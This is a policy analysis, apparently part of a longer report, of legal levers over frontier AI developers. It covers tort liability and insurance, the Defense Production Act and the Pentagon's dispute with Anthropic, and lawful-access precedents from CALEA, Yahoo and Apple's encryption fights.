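The prospect of paying damages gives a developer a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident costing $10 billion, and a $15 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution reduces the expected harm by $50 million (0.5% of $10 billion), so it is worth taking. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm would take it out of self-interest.

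The incentive weakens when the harm exceeds everything the firm owns, because a bankrupt firm cannot pay the rest and its shareholders lose only their shares. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof" problem. If the developer in the example were worth only $2 billion, the precaution would save it $10 million, so skipping the precaution would be cheaper.

Anthropic, worth about $1.75 trillion, could pay for a $10 billion accident but not for a pandemic that killed a million people. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess regulations, which would put the harm from those deaths at $13 trillion. The table below shows the expected saving from halving the risk of each disaster.

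| | $10 billion accident, risk cut from 1% to 0.5% | $13 trillion disaster, risk cut from 0.02% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Saving to society | $50 million | $1.3 billion |
| Saving to a firm worth $1.75 trillion | $50 million | $175 million |
| Saving to a firm worth $2 billion | $10 million | $200,000 |

Even the larger firm would spend at most $175 million on a precaution worth $1.3 billion to everyone else. The gap is probably wider in practice, because a company's market value would collapse after such a disaster and victims might be unable to prove which model was responsible. Liability therefore works better against moderate accidents that a developer can survive than against the catastrophes that worry safety researchers most.

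### Strict liability and punitive damages

Under ordinary negligence law, a developer pays for the harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays no matter how careful it was. Strict liability spares courts from deciding what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes every few months. It also gives developers a reason both to run fewer dangerous experiments and to run each one more carefully.

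However, strict liability does not increase a firm's assets, and it can make a poor firm less careful than negligence law would. In the earlier example, the firm worth $2 billion skips the $15 million precaution under strict liability because taking it would reduce the firm's expected liability by only $10 million. Under negligence law, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing if the accident still happens. The firm therefore takes the precaution, because doing so avoids the whole expected loss of $20 million (1% of $2 billion). This works only if the court can tell which precautions were reasonable and whether the firm took them.

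In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a different fix, punitive damages for near misses. If a small accident shows that a developer was risking a disaster too big to pay for, a court would charge the developer for that risk while it can still pay. Suppose a hack does $5 million of damage, and one in a thousand such hacks would become the $13 trillion disaster. Anthropic could pay at most $1.75 trillion, leaving $11.25 trillion uncovered. The court would add a thousandth of the uncovered amount, $11.25 billion, to the $5 million.

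Punitive damages of $11.25 billion would change any developer's behaviour, but that figure depends on the probability that a hack turns into a disaster, which nobody knows. If it were one in a million, the punitive award would fall to $11.25 million. The Constitution is also an obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and $11.25 billion is 2,250 times the $5 million in compensation. Weil's supporters could answer that the Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant risked as well as the harm that occurred, but a judge would still be reluctant to rely on a guess about a disaster that has never happened.

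### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear example

Governments can also require a company to carry insurance, as they do with drivers. Victims can then collect from the insurer, which has a reason to charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because utilities were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The operator of a large reactor site must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every large US reactor must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, the total is about $16 billion. After a serious accident, the operators give up their main legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. In return, the operators are not liable for damages above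 that total, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

The scheme has been adequate for past US accidents. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But a much worse accident would exhaust the scheme's funds. Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

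Price-Anderson is better at compensating victims than at making operators careful. The owner of the damaged reactor contributes no more to the shared pool than the owner of an undamaged one. Sharing the cost gives owners a reason to watch one another, but the cap removes any financial reason to prevent damage beyond $16 billion. Congress attracted companies to a dangerous industry partly by letting them pay less than the full cost of the worst accidents.

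An AI version might require five frontier developers to carry $500 million of insurance each and promise $10 billion each towards any accident. The responsible developer's insurance and the five contributions would together provide $50.5 billion, enough to cover the $10 billion accident but less than 0.4% of the $13 trillion disaster. The developers might inspect one another to protect their money, although they would be reluctant to show rivals their research and security. A scheme without a cap would preserve more of the incentive to be careful, but developers would be less likely to welcome it.

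### What insurers will cover

Insurers were backing away from AI risk before the Hugging Face attack. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Insurers have little past data for setting prices, and they worry that one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once, whereas a fire usually damages one building.

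The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although another source said the figure was much lower. $300 million is a little over two days of OpenAI's current revenue. Some specialist insurers sell AI cover, often after testing the customer's system, but mainly to businesses worried about chatbot mistakes. These insurers may make AI systems more reliable in ordinary use but do little to secure model weights.

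A government could demand proof of insurance from anyone selling a model in its market, wherever the company is based. If it demanded more coverage than insurers were willing to sell, it would have to let developers pledge their own assets instead. Anthropic and Google could probably do that, but a small competitor could not.

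## What emergency production laws would allow

When Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's contract terms in February 2026, he also threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA). Excluding Anthropic would make it lose customers, but the DPA might let the government force it to supply Claude. No president has used the law's strongest powers on an AI developer, but President Biden used a milder one to make developers report their safety tests.

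### The powers in the act

Congress passed the DPA less than three months after the Korean War began. It renewed only three of the original seven titles in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The lapsed powers included requisitioning property, capping prices and wages, and settling labour disputes.

Most of the remaining power to compel companies is in Title I. It lets the president put a government order, called a "rated order", ahead of a company's other work. If an engine maker has promised ten engines to an airline and the air force places a rated order for two, the air force gets its engines on time and the airline may have to wait. The Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year.

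The president can also require a company to accept a government contract if it can do the work. A broader power, called allocation, lets the president control how companies share out their goods, services and facilities, and attach whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, calls this the kind of language that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, quotes Baker and notes that presidents have barely used allocation since the Korean War.

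Under the Defense Production Act, "national defense" includes energy, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as the military, so a model that can break into power grids could plausibly fall within it. However, before using Title I to control a material's distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out both tests.

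Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government offer companies loans, purchases and subsidies, which they can refuse. Title VII lets it demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when it needs information to administer the act. The Commerce Department has long used this power to make manufacturers answer surveys about their capacity.

A person who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I of the DPA or a demand for information under Title VII faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Anthropic earns $10,000 in about four seconds at its October run rate, so the fine alone would not deter it. But executives will not want to risk prison, and the government can also ask a court for an injunction, so a developer could not count on paying the fine and continuing to disobey.

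The act also protects companies that obey. They don't owe damages for anything they did, or failed to do, because of a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering about 90 jets late during the Vietnam War. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the manufacturer was not liable for delays caused by giving military work priority, even where officials had requested that priority informally. A developer that delayed a product under a DPA order would have similar protection from customers' claims.

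### Steel mills and ventilators

During the Korean War, the government used allocation to divide steel, copper and aluminium between military and civilian producers. A refrigerator manufacturer could still choose its designs and customers, but it could buy only its share of the metal. This let the government limit a whole industry's output without taking over any factories.

President Truman went further in April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike. Fearing that the army would run short of weapons, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. Two statutes, including the DPA, allowed the government to take property in some circumstances, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. Truman instead claimed the Constitution gave him the power directly.

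The Supreme Court rejected that claim by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and came from neither. In a concurring opinion that courts now cite more often than Black's, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize companies to stop strikes and had decided against it.

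*Youngstown* would be a serious obstacle to seizing a frontier developer under the DPA. Congress let the act's requisition power lapse the year after the ruling, and a court could take that to mean Congress did not want presidents to have it. An order to supply a product would be easier to defend in court because Title I expressly allows such orders. But if officials used a series of Title I orders to decide what a developer trained, sold and kept secret, the developer could argue that they had effectively seized the company.

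In March 2020, early in the pandemic, President Trump told his health secretary to use the Defense Production Act to make General Motors accept a contract for ventilators, which the carmaker had never sold. The government later agreed to pay $489 million for 30,000 of them. The order is a weak precedent for forcing a company to make a new product, because General Motors had already begun working on ventilators with another company and never challenged the order.

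The government had a harder time with 3M, which makes respirator masks. The White House asked it to stop exporting American-made masks to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected publicly, warning of humanitarian consequences. Within days the two sides agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million masks over three months, mainly from China, and keep supplying its foreign customers. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) then used the allocation power to require its approval for exports of five kinds of protective equipment, with exceptions. According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA later acknowledged that it might have had too few trained staff to manage its use of the DPA.

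These cases suggest that companies usually cooperate with DPA orders when the government is buying something they are willing to sell. None of these orders required a company to make its product safer.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Biden's order of October 30, 2023 applied the Defense Production Act to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold California later used in SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies that crossed a threshold, or planned to, had to report on their training runs, security and red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

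The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose these duties. In late January 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) said that the reporting was about to begin. That September, the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports and estimated that the rule would cover no more than 15 companies. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so the duties lasted about a year.

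Biden's executive order on AI relied on the information-gathering power in Title VII of the Defense Production Act (DPA) rather than the stronger powers in Title I. His lawyers could argue that the government cannot plan for national defense without knowing what the country's AI industry can do. Republicans called the order "overreach", and their argument had some merit. The information-gathering power exists to help the government administer the DPA, which is mainly about supply, but the order also aimed to protect the public from dangerous models. No court settled whether the power could be used this way.

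The public knows little about what companies reported because the DPA keeps most such information confidential. Confidentiality probably made the reporting duty easier for developers to accept, but it also prevented outside researchers from checking the test results.

### The threat against Anthropic

Hegseth did not publicly say which part of the DPA he would use against Anthropic, but Rozenshtein thinks he probably meant Title I. The strength of Hegseth's case would have depended on whether he wanted an existing product on new terms or a new product.

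If the Pentagon wanted Claude without the contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, it could argue that it was ordering an existing product, since the model and its weights would be unchanged. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them.

The Commerce Department's regulations help Anthropic somewhat. Unless the department directs otherwise, a company may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale", or if the order is for an item it does not supply. The government could also rely on allocation, which lets the president set conditions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of that power arguably favours the government, while Charlie Bullock, lead author of the 2024 survey of existing AI powers, said that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk".

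The Pentagon would have a weaker case if it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Baker reports that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security believe the DPA lets the government require companies to supply things they do not ordinarily make. But he argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to give presidents that power. The government's best reply is that the act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology, which could cover retraining a model.

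Baker's reading is supported by the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive branch powers of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had just used the doctrine against Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could answer that Congress plainly meant the DPA to let presidents direct industry, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh had argued in 2025 that the doctrine should not apply to national security. That answer is good enough to defend an order for priority access to Claude, but much less convincing for an order to redesign Claude, since the act never mentions redesigning a product against its maker's wishes.

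Anthropic could also have raised a First Amendment objection. If training a model involves editorial choices, forcing the company to remove Claude's objections to autonomous weapons would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some decisions about what an algorithm displays are protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that principle goes. The First Amendment objection is weaker if the government only wants different contract terms, because those would not change what Claude says.

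Bullock predicted that Anthropic would probably comply with an order under protest while asking a judge to suspend it, since refusing would risk criminal penalties. Hegseth never issued the order. Baker points out that a government can often get its way because "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage", but Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms anyway. Hegseth had also made his threat to issue the order less believable by threatening to exclude Anthropic as a security risk. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth would have had trouble arguing that the military needed Claude badly enough to compel the company to provide it.

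### Four safety demands

In September 2026, Trump said that the Defense Production Act (DPA) and other existing laws already let the government rein in dangerous AI, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use* (Phillips, 2026). These laws probably do let the government get information from developers, but they probably don't let it stop a release. The DPA mainly helps the government obtain things, while many safety rules require a company to withhold or change a product.

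| Demand | Best provision | Main difficulty | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report test results | Title VII information power | It may not require new tests | Strong |
| Admit government testers | Title VII inspections, or a rated order for access | An inspection may not include experiments on an unreleased model | Moderate |
| Secure model weights | Terms in a government contract, or conditions on allocated chips | Contract terms may cover only the government's version | Strong for government systems, weak for the whole company |
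| Delay or halt a release | Allocation | The act addresses shortages rather than dangerous products | Weak |

A demand for existing test results closely resembles what Biden did, and it does not force a developer to make anything. The government's case would be strongest if it asked about dangers obviously connected to defense, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and weaker if it asked about political bias. A developer could object that the demand compels speech, but a confidential report of facts is easier to defend than a public statement of opinion. The bigger problem is that a developer that runs few tests has little to report. Requiring new tests would take either a broader reading of the information power or a testing contract.

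Testers could use Title VII's power to inspect "premises or property". This plainly covers visiting a data centre and looking at its records. It less clearly covers running thousands of experiments on a model, which would use the developer's computers and perhaps its engineers' time. A developer could also insist on a warrant, since the Supreme Court held in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need one if the owner refuses to let them in.

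For a released model, the government could avoid most of these problems by placing a rated order for ordinary access and running its own tests. Access to an unreleased model would be harder to compel. The government could argue that developers already provide access for testing as a service, since OpenAI and Anthropic let the Commerce Department's testing body examine models before release. The companies would reply that cooperating voluntarily with officials is different from selling a service. If a court sided with the government, developers that had cooperated would be easier to compel than those that hadn't, which would discourage future cooperation.

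The government could easily write security requirements into a contract for its own copy of a model. The developer would then have to protect that copy, but it could leave its unreleased models less secure. The government could pay for better security under Title III, though the company could decline the money. Biden's order required companies to describe their security but not to improve it.

A more ambitious plan would copy the wartime controls on metals. If the president found that advanced AI chips were scarce and essential to defense, he could divide the supply among developers and give larger shares to those with good security. This would fit the law's text better than a direct order to protect model weights, because chips can run short and allocation may come with conditions. But it would put the government in charge of one of the largest markets in the economy, and judges would probably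 want clearer authority from Congress. It would also do little about the chips developers already have.

Halting a release is the hardest demand to justify. The government could cite the Commerce Department's allocation rules, which allow orders that stop production of an item or prohibit use of a service, and FEMA's export restrictions, which kept masks from foreign buyers. But FEMA restricted exports because American hospitals were short of masks. A model can serve many customers at once, so blocking its release does not give the military more of it. A ban would also raise a stronger speech objection than a reporting duty, because courts are especially suspicious of orders that prevent publication.

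The government could delay a model indirectly by taking over some of the computing it needs. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips from a cloud company for a 90-day training run, and the military places a rated order with the cloud company for 40,000 of those chips. The developer has 60,000 left, so the run takes 150 days instead of 90. At $2 per chip per hour, the government would pay $288 million to use its 40,000 chips for those 150 days. The Defense Production Act (DPA) would protect the cloud company if the developer sued it for breaking their contract. The order would be legal if the military needed the computing. If officials only wanted to slow the developer down, a judge who found out could set the order aside.

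A joint delay would be easier to arrange if developers wanted one. Competitors that agree to hold back products normally risk an antitrust suit, but Title VII of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defense if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defense purposes. FEMA used this provision during the pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. It could also protect developers that agree to delay models until the models meet a common safety standard, although the government would need to show the connection to national defense, and developers could still refuse to join.

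Orders for information would probably not drive a developer abroad, since complying would cost little and moving would take years. A developer that expected officials to keep overriding its decisions would have more reason to build its next data centre in another country. Its American data centres would remain subject to the Defense Production Act in the meantime.

### Other emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act has harsher penalties than the DPA, including up to 20 years in prison. It lets the president block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. The president could use it to restrict a developer's foreign investors or customers, but it is a poor basis for regulating how an American company tests a model in the United States.

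Executive Order 14110 also used this act. It told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented computing power to train powerful models. The department proposed the rule in January 2024, but the Biden administration did not finalize it before leaving office.

The act's exception for "informational materials" might protect a chatbot's answers. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked parts of Trump's orders against TikTok. A developer would still be unwise to count on it and move its headquarters abroad, because becoming a foreign company would strengthen the president's claim that its dealings with Americans fell under the act.

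Under the Communications Act of 1934, the president can close or take over communications equipment in an emergency. One provision covers certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, which computers do. But the main power to shut down such devices is limited to those suitable for guiding a ship or aircraft from more than five miles away, a description that fits data centres poorly. A separate provision, which applies only during war or a threat of war, covers facilities for wire communication, and the government could argue that a data centre connected to the internet is one. Even if the government took control of a data centre this way, the developer's researchers would not be required to carry out safety tests.

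The Military Selective Service Act, better known as the basis for the draft, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders from the armed forces. It is the other seizure statute Truman could have used in 1952. It covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised the government to buy for the military, so it might apply to computer hardware but fits an AI service less well. Refusing to follow a safety rule for a consumer product would not trigger it.

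### The act's expiry and proposed limits

Presidents could soon lose most of their powers under the Defense Production Act. The act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap funding law signed that month moved the date to December 11. The extension (Congressional Record, 2026) changes only the date and places no limit on using the act for AI. In early December, Congress had still not passed a longer renewal.

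The main proposal is the DPA Modernization Act, which would renew the law until September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The bill would allow the president to use Title I only to address a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency that the government had formally declared. It would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000, which is about as much revenue as Anthropic takes in every 39 seconds.

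The bill's emergency requirement would not exempt AI developers. A president can declare a national emergency by proclamation, and might not need a new declaration for an AI model that was good at hacking, because a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks has been in force since 2015. The requirement would mainly make routine or pretextual orders easier to challenge. It would not affect the information power that Biden used, which is in Title VII. The bill mentions AI only as one of the fields that a new subcommittee on emerging technology would consider.

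Two House members tried to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill. Hill proposed extending the existing law to 2031 without new limits (*Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*), and Davidson proposed a separate amendment to add the full Modernization Act.

Congress has renewed parts of the DPA at least 53 times, so another extension is likely, perhaps after a short gap. The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During the earlier lapse, which included the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush used the draft law and other statutes to give military orders priority. If the DPA lapsed again, the government would lose the power to issue new rated orders and to demand test results under Title VII. The provisions on voluntary agreements and legal immunity would survive, so developers could still ask the government to approve a joint safety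 agreement.

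## Lawful-access orders to telephone, internet and phone companies

It is doubtful whether the Defense Production Act lets a president make a company redesign its product. But since 1994 another US law has required telephone companies to build networks that police can tap, and several governments have made similar demands of internet and phone companies. These lawful-access orders make a company give police or intelligence agencies access to communications or stored data. They are the closest precedent for making a frontier developer build testing access or monitoring into its products.

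### What Congress required of telephone companies

Police could once tap a telephone by attaching a wire to the line. Digital switches, mobile phones and call forwarding made that harder, so Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) in 1994. Under the Act, a telephone company must be able to isolate one customer's calls, let the government listen while they are happening, and send them to a location off the company's premises. It must also be able to provide details such as the numbers dialled. Police still need a court order or other lawful authorisation for each tap, and a company employee has to switch it on.

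The act does not let police or the FBI dictate the design of a network or forbid a new feature. Industry bodies write the technical standard, and a company that meets a published standard counts as complying. Anyone who thinks the standard is inadequate, including the FBI, can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to write a better one.

Private networks are exempt, and so are "information services", which include electronic messaging and online storage. A telephone company does not have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key, so it can lawfully sell encryption that it cannot break.

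Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for the changes. Equipment installed by January 1, 1995 counted as compliant until the government agreed to pay for upgrading it or the company replaced or substantially upgraded it. Companies generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves. A judge can order a company to comply only if police have no reasonable alternative and compliance is reasonably achievable. Under the US Code (2022), the penalty for disobeying such an order is at most $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

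### How the companies complied

The FBI published its technical requirements in June 1996. The industry's standard, published in December 1997, left out nine capabilities that the FBI wanted. In 1999, the FCC ordered companies to provide six of them. The industry appealed, and the FCC confirmed all six in April 2002, about three and a half years after the act's original deadline. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) attributes most of the delay on landline networks to the dispute over standards.

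The FBI estimated in 2006 that only 10–20% of landline switches had the wiretapping software running, compared with about 90% of newer mobile switches. Payment explains part of the difference. Companies that still had older switches to convert said they were waiting for FBI funding. Five landline companies told the inspector general that all 1,285 of their newer switches complied, but only 1,624 of their 4,135 older ones (39%) did. Neither the FBI nor the FCC could check the companies' figures, because the law did not require anyone to report compliance.

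The FBI had spent most of the money, $451.7 million, on software licences and only $7.5 million on installing, activating and testing the systems, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008). The promise of payment had given companies a reason to hold out. Two companies agreed to activate the software on 1,825 older switches for $4.5 million in total, but another asked for $170 million, and the FBI broke off negotiations.

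By March 2006 the FBI had not brought any enforcement actions. An industry representative took this as proof that companies were meeting their obligations, but local police said they didn't seek a court order when they knew a company couldn't carry out the tap. The FBI also said that it could not sue companies whose deadlines the FCC had extended. The delays did limited harm to investigations, since almost 90% of wiretaps were on mobile networks by then.

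In 2005 the FCC extended the act to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. It relied on a clause covering services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service. Universities and others sued, arguing that broadband was an exempt information service. The D.C. Circuit (2006) sided with the FCC, by two votes to one according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Affirms FCC CALEA Broadband Order* (2006). Senator Patrick Leahy, the act's main sponsor, objected that the ruling stretched a law about "the telephone system of 1994 to cover the Internet of 2006", as CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* reported. An FCC (2006) order gave the newly covered companies until May 14, 2007 to comply. The FCC also ruled that companies could not recover the cost of reconfiguring their networks, according to RCR Wireless'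 *CALEA rules for broadband Internet seem headed back to the FCC*.

### Yahoo and Lavabit

In 2007 Congress let intelligence agencies order American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. Yahoo refused, arguing that the orders violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. It lost in April 2008 before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. The government then asked the court to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day and to double the fine every week. The total would have reached $26 million after four weeks and $7.2 billion after twelve, about as much as Yahoo's revenue in 2008. Yahoo began complying in May and lost its appeal in August. It could not tell its users about the case, and most of the court papers stayed secret until 2014.

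A doubling fine would also work on a much richer company. The daily fine would start at less than two minutes' worth of Anthropic's sales, but by the eleventh week it would exceed a full day's sales. CALEA's flat fine of $10,000 a day would never become a serious cost for a company that size.

Lavabit was a small encrypted email service in Texas. In 2013 the FBI wanted data about one user, widely understood to be Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents about US surveillance. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect the data himself, but the FBI did not accept his terms and obtained a warrant for the private encryption keys, which would have exposed the traffic of all of Lavabit's roughly 400,000 users. Levison first handed over the keys as eleven pages of tiny, almost illegible print. A judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. He did so two days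 later and then closed the company.

Levison could close Lavabit because it was small and he owned it. Anthropic has public shareholders and long-term computing bills, so it could not realistically do the same. It could more easily withdraw a single product.

### The FBI's demand that Apple write new software

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered one attacker's work iPhone but did not have the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection and let the FBI try passcodes rapidly. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions.

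The FBI had chosen a sympathetic case. The attacker was dead, his employer owned the phone and agreed to the search, and Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people up to a month. Apple still refused, arguing that software made for one phone could endanger others, that governments would demand such software again, and that forcing engineers to write code would be compelled speech. It also pointed to CALEA, in which Congress had declined to let police dictate product designs. The government replied that CALEA's limits did not restrict other laws.

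A judge in Brooklyn rejected the government's reading of the All Writs Act in a similar case that month. In March the FBI paid an outside firm to unlock the San Bernardino phone and withdrew its demand, so no court settled whether Apple had to comply. The Justice Department's inspector general later weakened the claim that only Apple could help by finding that the firm had been close to a solution when the FBI went to court.

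### Australia's requests and notices

Australia passed a law in 2018 that specifically covers how agencies get help from companies, so they don't have to rely on a general statute like the All Writs Act. An agency can ask a company for voluntary help, and a company that agrees is protected from civil lawsuits over it. A technical assistance notice compels a company to give help it can already give, while a technical capability notice can require it to develop a new capability. When the law passed, a company that ignored a notice faced a penalty of up to about A$10 million.

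Agencies have rarely used their compulsory powers. In 2019–20 they made eleven voluntary requests and issued no notices (iTnews, *Law enforcement used encryption-busting laws 11 times last year*). New South Wales Police issued the first assistance notice the next year, during a murder investigation (iTnews, *NSW Police issues first coercive notice under encryption-busting powers*). The federal police issued their first two in 2023–24 (InnovationAus, *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical assistance*). The Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979* report for 2024–25 lists 58 voluntary requests and no notices of either kind that year, and no capability notices in 2023–24. These figures exclude ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, which may have used the powers more.

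Companies may be cooperating voluntarily because they know a notice could follow, or because the requests are easy to meet. The law also forbids the demands companies would resist most. An agency cannot make a company build a way to decrypt its customers' data, leave a security flaw unfixed, or create a weakness that would affect a whole class of technology. A company can ask for a retired senior judge and a technical expert to review a proposed capability notice. The Australian figures therefore show that a government can get routine help without many orders, but they are weak evidence of how a company would respond to a demand it considered dangerous.

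### Britain's notice to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also allows technical capability notices, with looser limits than Australia's. The government gave Apple one in January 2025. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, companies that receive such notices may not talk about them, but news of this one leaked within weeks. Computer Weekly later reported on a court document, based on "assumed facts", in which the notice covered all the data users store on iCloud, Apple's online storage service.

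The dispute centres on Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for most iCloud data only on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read the data even if a court orders it to. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. It said that ten kinds of data, including device backups, photos and notes, would lose the option of this protection, while messages and health records would stay fully encrypted. It also said that it had never built a back door into its products and never would. Apple said that British customers who already used the feature would have to switch it off, but *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (MacAnorak, 2026) reports that they still had it in September 2026.

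Apple challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The US government also helped Apple. President Trump compared the demand to something "you hear about with China", and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. Britain issued a new notice in September, reportedly limited to British users, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

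On November 19, 2026, the tribunal first confirmed publicly that Apple had received a notice. The government had argued that admitting this would damage national security, but the tribunal inferred that officials had themselves authorised press briefings (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). The judges expect the main hearing in the first half of 2027 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), so nobody has yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful.

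Each side can claim a partial success. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) suggests that Apple "effectively complied" by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection in the UK. The government says the notice only requires Apple to keep its ability to help investigators, and Apple does have that ability for customers without the feature. But Apple did not build a way into Advanced Data Protection, still offers it everywhere else, and went on selling iPhones in the UK.

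### Why some companies complied and others refused

| Case | Demand | Did a statute clearly allow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US telephone companies, from 1994 | Build in wiretapping | Yes | Slow compliance, fastest on new equipment |
| Yahoo, 2008 | Hand over foreigners' messages | Yes, according to two courts | Compliance under threat of fines |
| Lavabit, 2013 | Hand over keys that exposed every user | Disputed | Compliance, then closure |
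| Apple in the US, 2016 | Write software to weaken a phone's security | No | Refusal, and the FBI withdrew |
| Companies in Australia, since 2018 | Mostly voluntary help | Yes | Mostly cooperation, as far as the public can tell |
| Apple in Britain, since 2025 | Keep access to users' stored data | Probably, but a court has yet to decide | Removal of the feature, and a lawsuit |

A clear statute makes it much harder for a company to win in court. Yahoo lost twice in four months, while the FBI's reliance on a law from 1789 gave Apple a strong defence. But a statute does not guarantee that a company will build what the government wants. Apple resisted in both countries because each demand contradicted what it had told its customers about security. Telephone companies had never promised that police could not tap a line, so CALEA damaged their reputations much less.

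Payment and industry-written standards made CALEA easier for companies to accept, but they also slowed its implementation. Companies could wait to be paid before complying, and their representatives could outvote the FBI on technical standards. The FBI withdrew from work on one wireless standard in 2003 after the industry group had repeatedly rejected its proposals.

Secrecy helped the US government against Yahoo, which could not appeal to its customers or the press for support. Britain was less successful at keeping its notice secret, partly because millions of people could see that the feature had gone. Still, according to a letter from two members of Congress that Carmichael and colleagues quote, Britain let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but not Congress.

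These cases probably make resistance look more common than it is, because when a company quietly obeys a secret order, the public may never learn that the order existed.

### When intruders use the same door

Apple's main argument is that criminals and spies can exploit access built for the police. In 2024 investigators discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had broken into American telephone networks. The FCC said at least eight communications companies were affected. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had copied information that police requested under court orders. China could use such records to learn which of its agents the United States was watching.

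The hackers got into the networks partly through ordinary security flaws, so they might have stolen a great deal even without CALEA. An earlier case in Greece is better evidence that the access itself can be dangerous. In 2004 and 2005, intruders switched on wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's equipment there and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

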